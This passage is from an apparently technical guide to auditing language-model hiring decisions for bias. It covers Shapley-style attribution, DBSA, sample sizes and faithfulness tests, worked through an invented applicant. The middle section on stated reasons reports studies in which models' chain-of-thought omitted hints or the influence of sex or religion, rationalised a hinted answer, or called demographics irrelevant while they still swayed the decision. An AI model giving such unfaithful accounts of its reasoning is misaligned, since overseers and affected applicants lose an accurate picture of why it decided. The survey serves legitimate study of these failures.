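Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for test questions that also fits versions of a CV. If an auditor samples m versions and gets K answers to each, the variance of the overall average is

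(variance between versions + variance within versions / K) / m.

For a fixed number of runs, m × K, this is smallest when K is 1, so an auditor who wants an average over many combinations, such as a Shapley value, should test as many different combinations as possible and get one answer to each. To measure the effect of one particular deletion, the auditor instead needs many answers to just two versions of the text, one with the deletion and one without.

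### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, adapted Shapley values to models that return only text. Their method has six steps:

1. Split the prompt into parts and get one answer to the full prompt, the baseline answer.
2. Make one version without each part, and add a random sample of other combinations.
3. Get one answer to each version.
4. Measure how similar each answer is to the baseline answer.
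5. For each part, average the similarities of all versions that contain it and subtract the average for all versions that lack it.
6. Rescale the scores and display them as colours over the text.

For step 4, the software turns each answer into a list of word counts and gives less weight to words that occur in many answers, a scheme called TF-IDF. It then computes the cosine similarity of two lists a and b:

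cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b).

The result is 1 for answers with the same words in the same proportions and 0 for answers with no words in common. With plain counts, "I would invite this applicant" and "I would reject this applicant" score 0.80, because they share four of five words. "Reject" and "This candidate should not proceed" score 0. TF-IDF lowers the first score, but the second stays at 0 because the answers share no words to weight.

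Because the method uses only one baseline answer, chance can reverse the whole explanation. If the model answers Anna's CV with a single word, the baseline is "reject" 60% of the time. Her experience line then gets a negative score because it makes "reject" less likely. The other 40% of the time, the baseline is "invite" and the same line gets a positive score.

Despite the method's name, step 5 also does not compute Shapley values, because it gives every tested combination the same weight. With all combinations included, the result is the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) describes it as the expected change in a prediction when one adds a feature. Shapley weights cancel out when one adds up the scores, as *Dimensions of Power* (2026) shows, but Banzhaf weights do not. If four parts of Anna's CV each signalled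 her sex, their Shapley values of −0.05 would add up to the full effect of −0.20. Their Banzhaf values would be −0.025 each, because only one in eight combinations of the other three parts contains none of them, and would add up to −0.10, half of the real effect.

A setting called the sampling ratio determines how many combinations the software tests. At zero, it tests only the single deletions, so its results amount to rescaled leave-one-out scores, which miss redundant words. Vitale and colleagues report a ratio of zero for their version of the method. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that extra combinations improved on single deletions only when the ratio was at least about 0.4. At that ratio, the software tests roughly 400 versions of a ten-line CV and 400,000 versions of a twenty-line one.

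TokenSHAP was tested by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether they got lower scores than the real ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 when scores were assigned at random. Random scores should show almost no gap, so at least half of TokenSHAP's gap may be an artefact or noise.

### Comparing answers in free text

Many newer tools compare embeddings instead of word counts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts on similar subjects usually get similar lists. But texts with similar lists can still state different decisions. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software meant to flag rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. The software missed all 56 harmful changes. One turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", and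 the two sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a sentence about grant funding gave a higher similarity to the original (0.98) than adding the words "very well" (0.96).

Some embeddings do better. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine set-ups ranked the paraphrase as more similar in 79% to 90% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These tests used only ten pairs of each kind. Asking a language model to judge similarity can also be unreliable. In *MaxShapley* (2025), two answers that meant the same to human readers got average scores of 0.3 and 1.0.

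An invitation and a rejection from the same employer may share most of their wording, so the auditor of Anna's CV should extract the decision from each answer and count the invitations. Similarity scores are better suited to answers without a fixed decision, such as legal advice. Before relying on a similarity measure, the auditor can test it on two letters with nearly the same wording but opposite decisions, and on two rejections worded differently.

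### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

TokenSHAP does not show whether a score is larger than chance would produce. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this with Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), which collects repeated answers and tests whether each word's effect is statistically significant.

The software replaces one word at a time with a near neighbour, such as "manager" for "executive". In theory these are the words with the closest embeddings, but in practice the researchers asked GPT-4 for synonyms. By default the software collects 40 answers to the original text and 40 to each altered one. It computes an embedding for every answer and measures the distance between every two answers, both within each group and across the groups. It then combines them into the energy distance:

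E = 2A − B − C.

A is the average distance between an original answer and an altered one, B is the average distance between two original answers, and C is the average distance between two altered answers. If replacing the word makes no difference, answers from different groups are about as far apart as answers from the same group, and E is close to zero.

For one-word decisions, the distance can be 0 when two answers match and 1 when they differ. E then equals 2(p − q)², where p and q are the two shares of "invite" answers. A change from 0.40 to 0.60 gives 0.08, and a change from 0.40 to 0.50 gives 0.02, so halving the effect cuts E to a quarter. A change from 0.60 to 0.40 also gives 0.08, so E does not show whether a word helped or harmed the applicant.

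The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the replacement had no effect. To estimate it, the software randomly splits all 80 answers into two groups of 40 and recomputes the energy distance, repeating this 500 times. The estimate is the share of splits whose distance matches or exceeds the observed one. The software then averages the scores and p-values over a word's replacements and occurrences.

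In one example, a model gave legal advice in response to two prompts. Its answers to one depended most on the alleged crime, but its answers to the other were sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. Rauba and colleagues treat this as an undesired reliance that could prompt further investigation, and the result supports little more than that. If the advice repeats the person's name, a new name changes the text of every answer even when the advice stays the same. An auditor could rule this out by deleting names from the answers before comparing them.

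Near neighbours, like other realistic replacements, usually preserve the signs of a person's sex, so DBSA is poorly suited to finding bias. The published word lists replace "his" with "their", "its" and "her", and only "her" reverses the person's sex. If "her" gave a p-value of 0.01 and the others gave 0.50 and 0.60, the average would be 0.37, and "his" would appear to have no significant effect. An average of p-values is also not a p-value. A bias audit therefore needs a separate result for each replacement.

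Rauba and colleagues also ranked the words of a prompt by how sensitive each of seven models was to them. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. They conclude that different models are sensitive to different words. But noise could also produce low correlations, and in their medical example none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect.

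### Pairs that share an answer

Pairing each of 40 original answers with each of 40 altered answers gives 1,600 pairs. A single odd answer affects 40 of them, so the pairs are not independent. Treating them as independent in a statistical test would produce significant results far too often.

DBSA's main test avoids this mistake. It shuffles whole answers and then recomputes every distance, so all of an odd answer's distances move with it to its new group. The paper's appendix also contains alternative code that appears to shuffle the similarity scores instead. That would separate scores that depend on the same answer and make the p-values unreliable. The companion paper, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), states that one must shuffle the answers because the scores are correlated. Anyone reading an audit based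 on DBSA should check which version the auditor ran.

The companion paper also corrects a smaller flaw. If none of the 500 shuffles matches the observed distance, the original code returns an impossible p-value of zero. The later formula is (1 + number of matching shuffles) / (1 + number of shuffles), so the p-value from 500 shuffles is always at least 1/501, or about 0.002.

Even with a correct shuffle, the result can depend on the choice of measure. In the companion paper, Rauba and colleagues added "Act as a doctor" to a health question and tested whether the answers changed. The effect was not significant with one embedding model but was significant with three others (p < 0.001). It also became significant when they kept the first embedding model and switched to energy distance. An organisation could therefore pick the combination of embedding model and distance that clears it, unless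 the auditor fixes both in advance.

They also found that changes were harder to detect in long prompts. At 800 and 900 tokens, no instruction had a significant effect, not even "Act as a comedian". An instruction and a CV together can easily be that long, so finding no significant words is weak evidence that no word matters.

### What randomness does to Shapley values

When a model's answers vary randomly, Shapley values may not add up to the difference in score between the full CV and the empty one. Naudot and colleagues show that this can happen when the software queries the model again each time it needs a score. For example, the score for a CV with only the experience line is added when calculating that line's Shapley value and subtracted when calculating the name's. These terms cancel out in the sum only if both calculations use the same score.

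Suppose the auditor tests only the experience line and the name, with five answers per version. The true scores are +0.20 and −0.20, which add up to 0. The software tests the experience-only version twice and gets three invitations the first time (0.60) and four the second (0.80). Every figure except the 0.80 happens to be exact. The experience line gets +0.20 and the name gets −0.30, so the scores add up to −0.10 instead of 0.

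Naudot and colleagues' remedy is to cache the first result for each version and reuse it. The scores then add up correctly, but this is no evidence that they are accurate. If the stored figure is 0.80, for example, the scores are +0.30 and −0.30, which add up to 0 as required but are both wrong. Naudot and colleagues also warn that caching can make a model seem less random than it is. Averaging several answers per version brings the scores closer to the truth, but if each calculation uses fresh draws, the scores still may not add up correctly.

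Sliding windows stop the scores from adding up to the total effect, even when the model's answers are not random. With a window of two parts, Anna's name got −0.10, the neighbouring chess club −0.05 and her experience +0.20, which add up to 0.05 instead of 0. The unequal scores for the name and the club also violate symmetry, the rule that parts with identical effects get identical scores. Naudot and colleagues prove both failures with an invented example of four parts. In their calculation, they leave out the parts outside the window, which their method keeps in place. The corrected scores (1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, for a total effect of 2) still show both failures.

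They measured speed and agreement using GPT-4.1 mini, which had to name a disease from a list of symptoms. The standard for comparison was a full Shapley calculation with fresh answers. They measured speed on lists of four to ten symptoms, with two runs for each length.

| Method | Agreement with the standard | Growth in running time | Model calls for ten parts, one answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
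| Shapley, fresh answers | is the standard | exponential | 10,240 |
| Shapley, cached answers | most stable | exponential | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three | in between | roughly linear | at most 64 |
| Leave-one-out | fluctuated most | roughly linear | 11 |

The paper plots agreement and time but doesn't print the values. The call counts follow from its formulas. The standard contains random answers, so some of the disagreement comes from noise in the standard rather than errors in the faster methods.

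### How many answers are enough

For decisions, the auditor can calculate the number of answers beforehand. It depends on the smallest difference worth finding and on two error rates. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists, usually 80%. For two shares p and q, each version needs about

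n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

answers, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. Telling 0.60 from 0.40 takes about 95 answers per version. Telling 0.50 from 0.40 takes about 385, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. With DBSA's default of 40 answers per version, a test of the two shares would detect a change from 0.40 to 0.60 only about 45% of the time.

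If the model answers in one token and the interface returns token probabilities, the auditor can skip nearly all of this. Miller recommends using the probabilities because they remove the randomness of the draw, leaving only small rounding differences. He advises against lowering the temperature for the same purpose. At temperature zero, applicants with a 0.10 or 0.49 chance of acceptance would both practically always be rejected, so a word that raised someone's chance from 0.10 to 0.49 would appear to have no effect, while one that raised it from 0.49 to 0.51 would appear decisive. Temperature zero is the right setting only if the employer uses it.

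### Two hundred words, ten false alarms

A test at the 5% level wrongly flags about one in twenty words that have no effect, so an auditor who tests 200 such words will find about ten that look significant. A critic of the employer could quote those ten, and a careless auditor could invent an explanation for each.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 200 words, each p-value has to be below 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. A stricter level takes more answers, as the figures for telling 0.60 from 0.40 with 80% power show:

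| Planned tests | Level for each test | Answers per version | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and chess club deleted together | 0.05 | 95 | 190 |
| 20 lines, one at a time | 0.0025 | 180 | 3,780 |
| 200 words, one at a time | 0.00025 | 244 | 49,044 |

The totals assume that the auditor reuses one set of answers to the original CV. This saves runs, but if that set contains unusually few invitations, many deletions will seem to help Anna. The last row also needs at least 3,999 shuffles in a test like DBSA's, since 500 cannot produce a p-value below 0.002.

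At 1,000 tokens per run, the last row means the model reads 49 million tokens for one applicant. Embeddings add little to the cost. Rauba and colleagues estimate that embedding 50,000 altered prompts costs $2 to $13 at January 2025 prices.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/200, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It then flags every word up to the last one whose p-value is no larger than its threshold. This usually limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words to 5%. That suits a first search, since the auditor can then retest the flagged words with new answers.

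Choosing the test in advance saves the most runs. An auditor who suspects sex discrimination can write down beforehand that the test will delete the name and the chess club together, and then needs only 190 runs. The plan should also fix the prompt, the measure and the number of answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that researchers can quickly try many prompts, settings and ways of reading the output. Each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm.

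### Many answers about one CV

An auditor who collected 10,000 answers to Anna's CV could estimate her chance of an interview to within about 0.01, but would still have studied only one applicant.

This limit is easier to overlook when an auditor pools several answers for each of many CVs. Miller warns that pooling all answers as if they were independent gives the wrong margin of error, and recommends first averaging the answers to each question. For a bias audit, that means averaging by CV. *GYROval* (2026) applies a correction from survey research called the design effect:

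design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1).

Here k is the number of answers per CV, and ρ measures how much more alike answers to the same CV are than answers to different CVs. Suppose an auditor collects 200 answers for each of 50 CVs, and ρ is 0.10. The design effect is 20.9, so the 10,000 answers give as much information about the average over applicants as about 480 independent ones. Collecting one answer for each of 10,000 different CVs would give 10,000 independent answers for estimating that average, but it would hardly help to explain what happened to Anna.

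## Asking the model for its reasons

The tests described so far can take hundreds or thousands of runs for one applicant. With a single request, the employer can instead ask the model why it rejected Anna and get a fluent answer that fits in a letter. The answer will probably be plausible, because language models learn from text in which people give reasons. Whether it is faithful depends partly on what the employer asks for.

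### Reasons, word lists and reasoning

If the employer asks for reasons after the decision, the model writes new text from a prompt that now contains Anna's CV, the word "reject" and the question. This text need not describe the calculation that produced "reject". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it combined addition with a kind of lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, as schools teach.

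The employer could instead ask for a list of the decisive words, which is easier to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model propose an edit to the input that would reverse its decision, and counts the edit as faithful if the decision does reverse. Earlier work found models unreliable at this, proposing edits that were either larger than necessary or too small to change the decision. Like leave-one-out, the check can also miss words that matter. Even if the model correctly listed "women's chess club", deleting that line alone would leave Anna at 0.40.

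Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. This text has a better claim to be an explanation because the answer can draw on it. But a model can also work backwards from an answer. In another of Barez and colleagues' examples, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, and an analysis of the model's internals showed that it had picked 0.8 because that value led to 4.

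### Changing the input and reading the account

The usual way to test a model's stated reasons is to change something in the input, see whether the decision changes, and then check whether the reasons mention what was changed. The reasons can fail by leaving out something that affected the decision or by citing something that had no effect.

Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. In one experiment, they gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and according to Barez and colleagues the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Turpin and colleagues also reported that the models' explanations did not mention the influence of social stereotypes on their answers.

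*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) builds a hiring example on that work. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of strengths. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, and the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age in 62% of the first set and 72% of the second, but never mentioned sex in either.

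They turned this comparison into a score. The actual effect of a fact, such as an applicant's sex, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers after and before the change. For a yes-or-no decision whose probability goes from p to p′, that is

D = p′ ln(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′) / (1 − p)).

A change from 0.40 to 0.60 gives an actual effect of 0.08. The stated effect is the share of explanations that cite the fact as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between actual and stated effects across all the facts in a question. This score can be high even when explanations rarely cite the influential facts. If three facts had actual effects of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 and the explanations cited them 1%, 2% and 4% of the time, the score would be the maximum of 1, although 96% of the explanations would omit the most influential fact.

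### Measurements on reasoning models

Later studies tested whether models trained to reason at length give better accounts of how they reach their answers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the design with twelve open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, for example by attributing that answer to a Stanford professor or a leaked answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. Models acknowledged the leaked key most often (79.4%), the professor less often (53.9%), and a claim that they had given the same answer before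 least often (35.5%). Model size made little difference to these rates.

The exact rates deserve little weight. The overall rate of acknowledgement was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and 82.6% when keywords and a panel of three other models were used. For one Qwen model, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its earlier figure, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. Young also compared only one answer with the hint and one without, so some models may have reached the hinted answer by chance. In those cases, an explanation that didn't mention the hint would be accurate.

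An employer may not see the model's reasoning, since some providers don't return it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of cases, such words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. The keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", so some matches probably had nothing to do with the hint. Still, the size of the gap suggests that an explanation based on the visible answer omits much of what the model wrote in its reasoning.

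Exam questions with hints are a poor substitute for decisions about people, which Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Where they found that sex or ethnicity affected hiring decisions without being mentioned, the effect favoured women and minorities. In another test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decisions differed within a pair, it cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it rejected one application, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

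That 12.4% probably overstates the concealment. The published effect and p-value imply that the decision differed in roughly 350 of 2,500 pairs, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Many of these differences may be random, and religion would not explain those. The finding that religion affected approvals overall would still hold.

A model can mention a characteristic in its explanation and still misstate its effect. Grok 4.1 Fast often brought up loan applicants' demographics and then dismissed them as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count this as a mention, but the dismissal would be false if the demographics affected the decision.

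### When a word acts through the reasoning

Suppose the model writes "Her experience is limited" about Anna and "His experience is solid" about a man with the same record, and then decides accordingly. This reasoning influenced the decisions, but it omits why the model judged the same record differently.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate these effects with a method called causal mediation analysis. In Anna's case, an auditor would prepare one CV with her name and the chess club and one without them, have the model write its reasoning for each, and then exchange the reasoning. In these invented figures, averaged over many drafts, most of the effect passes through the text:

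| CV | Reasoning that follows it | Chance of "invite" |
|---|---|---|
| Without signs of sex | Written for this CV | 0.60 |
| With signs of sex | Written for the other CV | 0.55 |
| Without signs of sex | Written for the other CV | 0.45 |
| With signs of sex | Written for this CV | 0.40 |

Changing only the CV gives the direct effect, 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05. Changing only the reasoning gives the indirect effect, 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15. Here the two add up to the total effect of −0.20, but they don't always.

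Zaman and Srivastava gave models hints and ran this analysis on reasoning that never mentioned them. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three of their small models on all three sets of questions. They conclude that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Only 36% of the mentions reported by their automated judge were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When they repeated two of their other faithfulness tests on texts without any of the hint's words, their findings held.

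They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, a small Gemma model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. A model that mentioned it only 13% of the time would reach about the same figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89), but Anna gets only one letter. If the explanation in that letter leaves out her sex, calling it incomplete rather than unfaithful doesn't help her.

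### Attribution graphs

Indirect influence is also a problem for methods that score words. If an auditor measures how each line of the CV affects the final answer while keeping the written reasoning fixed, the chess club may score close to zero because its influence came earlier, when the model wrote "limited".

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces this influence with a method called CAGE. For each sentence the model wrote, CAGE uses an ordinary attribution method, such as deletion or integrated gradients, to score the influence of all earlier text, including the model's own sentences. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each sentence add up to one. The result is a graph with arrows from earlier text to later text.

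Suppose the sentence "Her experience is limited" gets 0.7 of its influence from the chess club and 0.3 from the experience line. The answer gets 0.80 from that sentence, 0.05 directly from the chess club and 0.15 directly from the experience line. Judged by direct influence alone, experience matters three times as much as the club. Multiplying along each path and adding up the paths gives 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.61 for the club and 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.39 for experience. For longer texts, the same calculation is

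Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where A is the table of direct influences, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and each further power of A adds paths with one more step.

To test the scores, Walker and Ewetz replaced the sentences of a prompt with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and recorded how fast the probability of the original output fell. A faster fall means the scores ranked the influential sentences higher. They compared CAGE with the same attribution methods restricted to direct influence, on Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE did better in all 80 published comparisons, by an average of 16% on maths problems and 11% on two other tasks. Some of the gains were tiny, and the comparisons share models and questions, so they are not 80 independent confirmations. The paper's headline figure of 40%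 comes from a different test, which measured how evenly the scores covered the sentences needed to solve a maths problem.

The graph has two weaknesses in a discrimination case. It drops negative scores, so an auditor again has to explain "reject" rather than "invite" to see what harmed Anna. It also has the flaws of the scoring method used to build it. With leave-one-out scores, for example, no path would lead back to her name or the chess club if either alone were enough to make the model write "limited".

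### What stated reasons are good for

A model's own account can still contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They collected decisions and explanations from 18 models on topics such as heart disease and staff turnover. Other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

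(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The models scored between 11% and 36.5%. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, so a model's explanation seems to draw a little on information that other models lack. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations also helped people make such predictions, though how much depended on how the researchers constructed the similar cases.

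These figures are averages, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. On an income-prediction task, however, changing a person's education made misleading explanations more likely, but changing their sex or race did not.

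Stated reasons have practical advantages whether or not they are faithful. Anna can read them without training and compare them with her file. If the letter lists three years of experience and her CV shows five, the letter is wrong. A written reason may also commit the employer to a position. If the employer told Anna that she needed two more years, it would struggle to explain inviting a man with the same record. But the employer could ask the model for several accounts and send the safest one, so this works best if the employer has to keep the first.

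A stated reason can justify a decision without explaining how the model reached it. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tests whether the steps of an explanation support the answer by giving a second model only those steps, without the original problem, and checking whether it reaches the correct answer. The steps were enough about 95% of the time for maths problems that GPT-4o mini had solved, but under 40% of the time for questions that required looking up several facts. The test doesn't show whether the first model used those steps to reach its answer.

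That may be enough when the reason is a fixed requirement. If a job requires a driving licence and Anna has none, the rejection is justified whatever happened inside the model, as long as the employer also turned away everyone else without one. But the model can apply a reason like "limited experience" to one applicant and not to another with the same record, as it did with the debt ratio in the loan applications. To find out whether that happened to Anna, someone has to compare her with the applicants the employer invited, or change her CV and run the model again.

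## Checking whether an explanation is faithful

Suppose a piece of software has scored every line of Anna's CV and identified her experience as the main reason for "reject". Since nobody can observe the model's reasons, an auditor can only predict what should happen if the explanation is right and test that prediction. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because an explanation that fails them is not worth testing further.

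### Repeating the explanation

The auditor first reruns the same method on the same CV and model, with new random draws. Kernel SHAP, LIME and TokenSHAP each test a random selection of versions of the CV, and the model's answers may also vary randomly. Suppose two lines have true scores of 0.10 and 0.08, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03 (its typical distance from the true score). The weaker line then ranks above the stronger one in about a third of runs, so an employer could keep rerunning the software until a convenient line ranked first.

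Passing this check proves little. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an "explanation" that reports the largest number in a person's data. This explanation produces the same result every time, whichever model it is applied to.

An auditor who can train models can guard against this by also explaining a second model that has learned nothing. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, and trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. When they explained both with SHAP, a widely used family of tools for computing Shapley values, the explanations were hard to tell apart.

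### Comparing methods

The next check is to apply a second method, as Jain and Wallace did with attention weights. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction by a model trained on income data. One version of SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Anna's name, for example, has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of −0.10, and both are correct. The auditor has to work out what each score predicts, then run the model on a version of the CV that tests those predictions.

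Agreement between methods is also weak evidence. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) calls this test circular because it rewards methods for resembling each other. Two methods that each delete one line at a time would agree that Anna's name made no difference.

### Deleting the named words, then keeping only those

If certain words led to "reject", deleting them should make "reject" less likely, and a CV that contains only those words should still get "reject". Two measures, which Huang and Chan trace to work by DeYoung and colleagues in 2020, turn this into numbers:

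comprehensiveness = P(reject, full CV) − P(reject, CV without the named words)

sufficiency = P(reject, full CV) − P(reject, only the named words).

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The model assigns Anna's full CV a 0.60 probability of "reject". The table of her eight CVs gives the other figures.

| Parts named as the reason | "Reject" without them | Comprehensiveness | "Reject" with only them | Sufficiency |
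|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience line | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Name | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Name and chess club | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The experience line fails both tests. Deleting it makes a rejection more likely, and keeping only that line makes a rejection less likely. The name and the chess club together pass both tests. The name alone passes the sufficiency test but has a comprehensiveness of zero, because the chess club still signals Anna's sex after the name is deleted.

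The same example shows a flaw in sufficiency. An empty CV also has a 0.60 chance of "reject", so an explanation that named nothing would have a sufficiency of 0 and appear to account for the whole decision. The auditor should therefore always also report the result for the empty text.

Both tests also produce text unlike the model's training data. Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of a change to the input within a stated tolerance. If the Shapley value of Anna's name is treated as a prediction, it is wrong by 0.10, so it fails at any tolerance below that. The second, validity, requires the model to have been trained to handle the altered input. Giving an ordinary language model only three words of a CV violates this condition. Sufficiency tests are usually worse in this respect than deletion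 tests because they leave only a fragment of the text.

### Why deletion tests favour methods that delete

When an explanation names a single word, its comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out ranks words by this score, so other methods can tie with it in a one-word test but can't beat it. Huang and Chan similarly argue that value zeroing, which sets a token's internal numbers to zero and measures the effect, should in theory do best in any test that zeroes tokens and tracks the change in probability.

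The advantage can disappear when the test deletes several words. Suppose Anna's CV also contains a misspelt job title, which adds 0.05 to the chance of "reject" whatever else is in the CV. Leave-one-out gives the misspelling 0.05 and the name and the chess club 0 each. Shapley values for the "reject" output are 0.05 for the misspelling and 0.10 each for the name and the club.

| Method | First deletion | Fall in "reject" after one deletion | Second deletion | Fall after two deletions |
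|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Misspelling | 0.05 | Name or club (tied) | 0.05 |
| Shapley values | Name or club (tied) | 0 | The other of the two | 0.20 |

Leave-one-out looks more faithful than Shapley values if the test deletes one part, but less faithful if it deletes two. Whoever sets the number of deletions can therefore decide which method looks better. An auditor can reduce the problem by fixing that number in advance and testing a method with a kind of change the method doesn't use, such as replacing the name instead of deleting it.

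### Controlling how much text remains

Deleting words in ranked order ignores how large the scores are. Huang and Chan studied softer tests, designed for generative models, that use the scores as probabilities. In the sufficiency test, a token with a score of 0.9 stays in the text 90% of the time and a token with a score of 0.2 stays 20% of the time. In the comprehensiveness test, the score is the probability of removal. The software draws several such texts at random and measures how far the probabilities of the next token move, using the Hellinger distance:

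H = √[ ½ Σ (√p − √p′)² ].

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, with p as its probability for the full text and p′ as its probability for the altered text. If "reject" falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and "invite" rises to match, H is 0.14. The software then divides by H₀, the distance between the full text and a text with every token zeroed:

soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H / H₀.

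Here a high value is good on both measures. Neither measure can be computed if the model gives the same probabilities for the empty text as for the full text, as it does in Anna's case.

Huang and Chan noticed that a method that gives words higher scores on average keeps more text in the sufficiency test, which helps it whether or not it picked the right words. Suppose one method gives three words 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04. The ranking is the same, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second about 1.

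The effect was large in practice. On film reviews, with a small Llama model, assigning scores at random kept 80 words on average, while all but one of the real methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scoring ranked second of eight on soft sufficiency, with 0.132. Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words, ranked first with 0.138, and the third-ranked method had 0.089.

Their remedy is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

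(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of tokens. In the example with three words, α = ½ turns the second method's scores into the first's, so the two methods get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarised each method by the area under its curve.

With equal amounts of text, random scores fell to last place for sufficiency on the film reviews for both the Llama model and a Mistral model. Value zeroing, which had come last in the old test, came first on one model and second on the other. Across all five datasets, no method was clearly the best.

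The correction worked less well for comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan's method had the best average on both models, but random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. On a set of single sentences with a positive or negative tone, random scores came first on one model and second on the other. A high comprehensiveness score therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the result for random scores on the same texts.

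The ranking also depends on whether the test lets the attention weights change. Zeroing a token normally changes the model's attention to all the others. When Huang and Chan held the weights at their original values, their own method dropped from first to seventh of nine in average comprehensiveness on one of the models.

### Planting a rule

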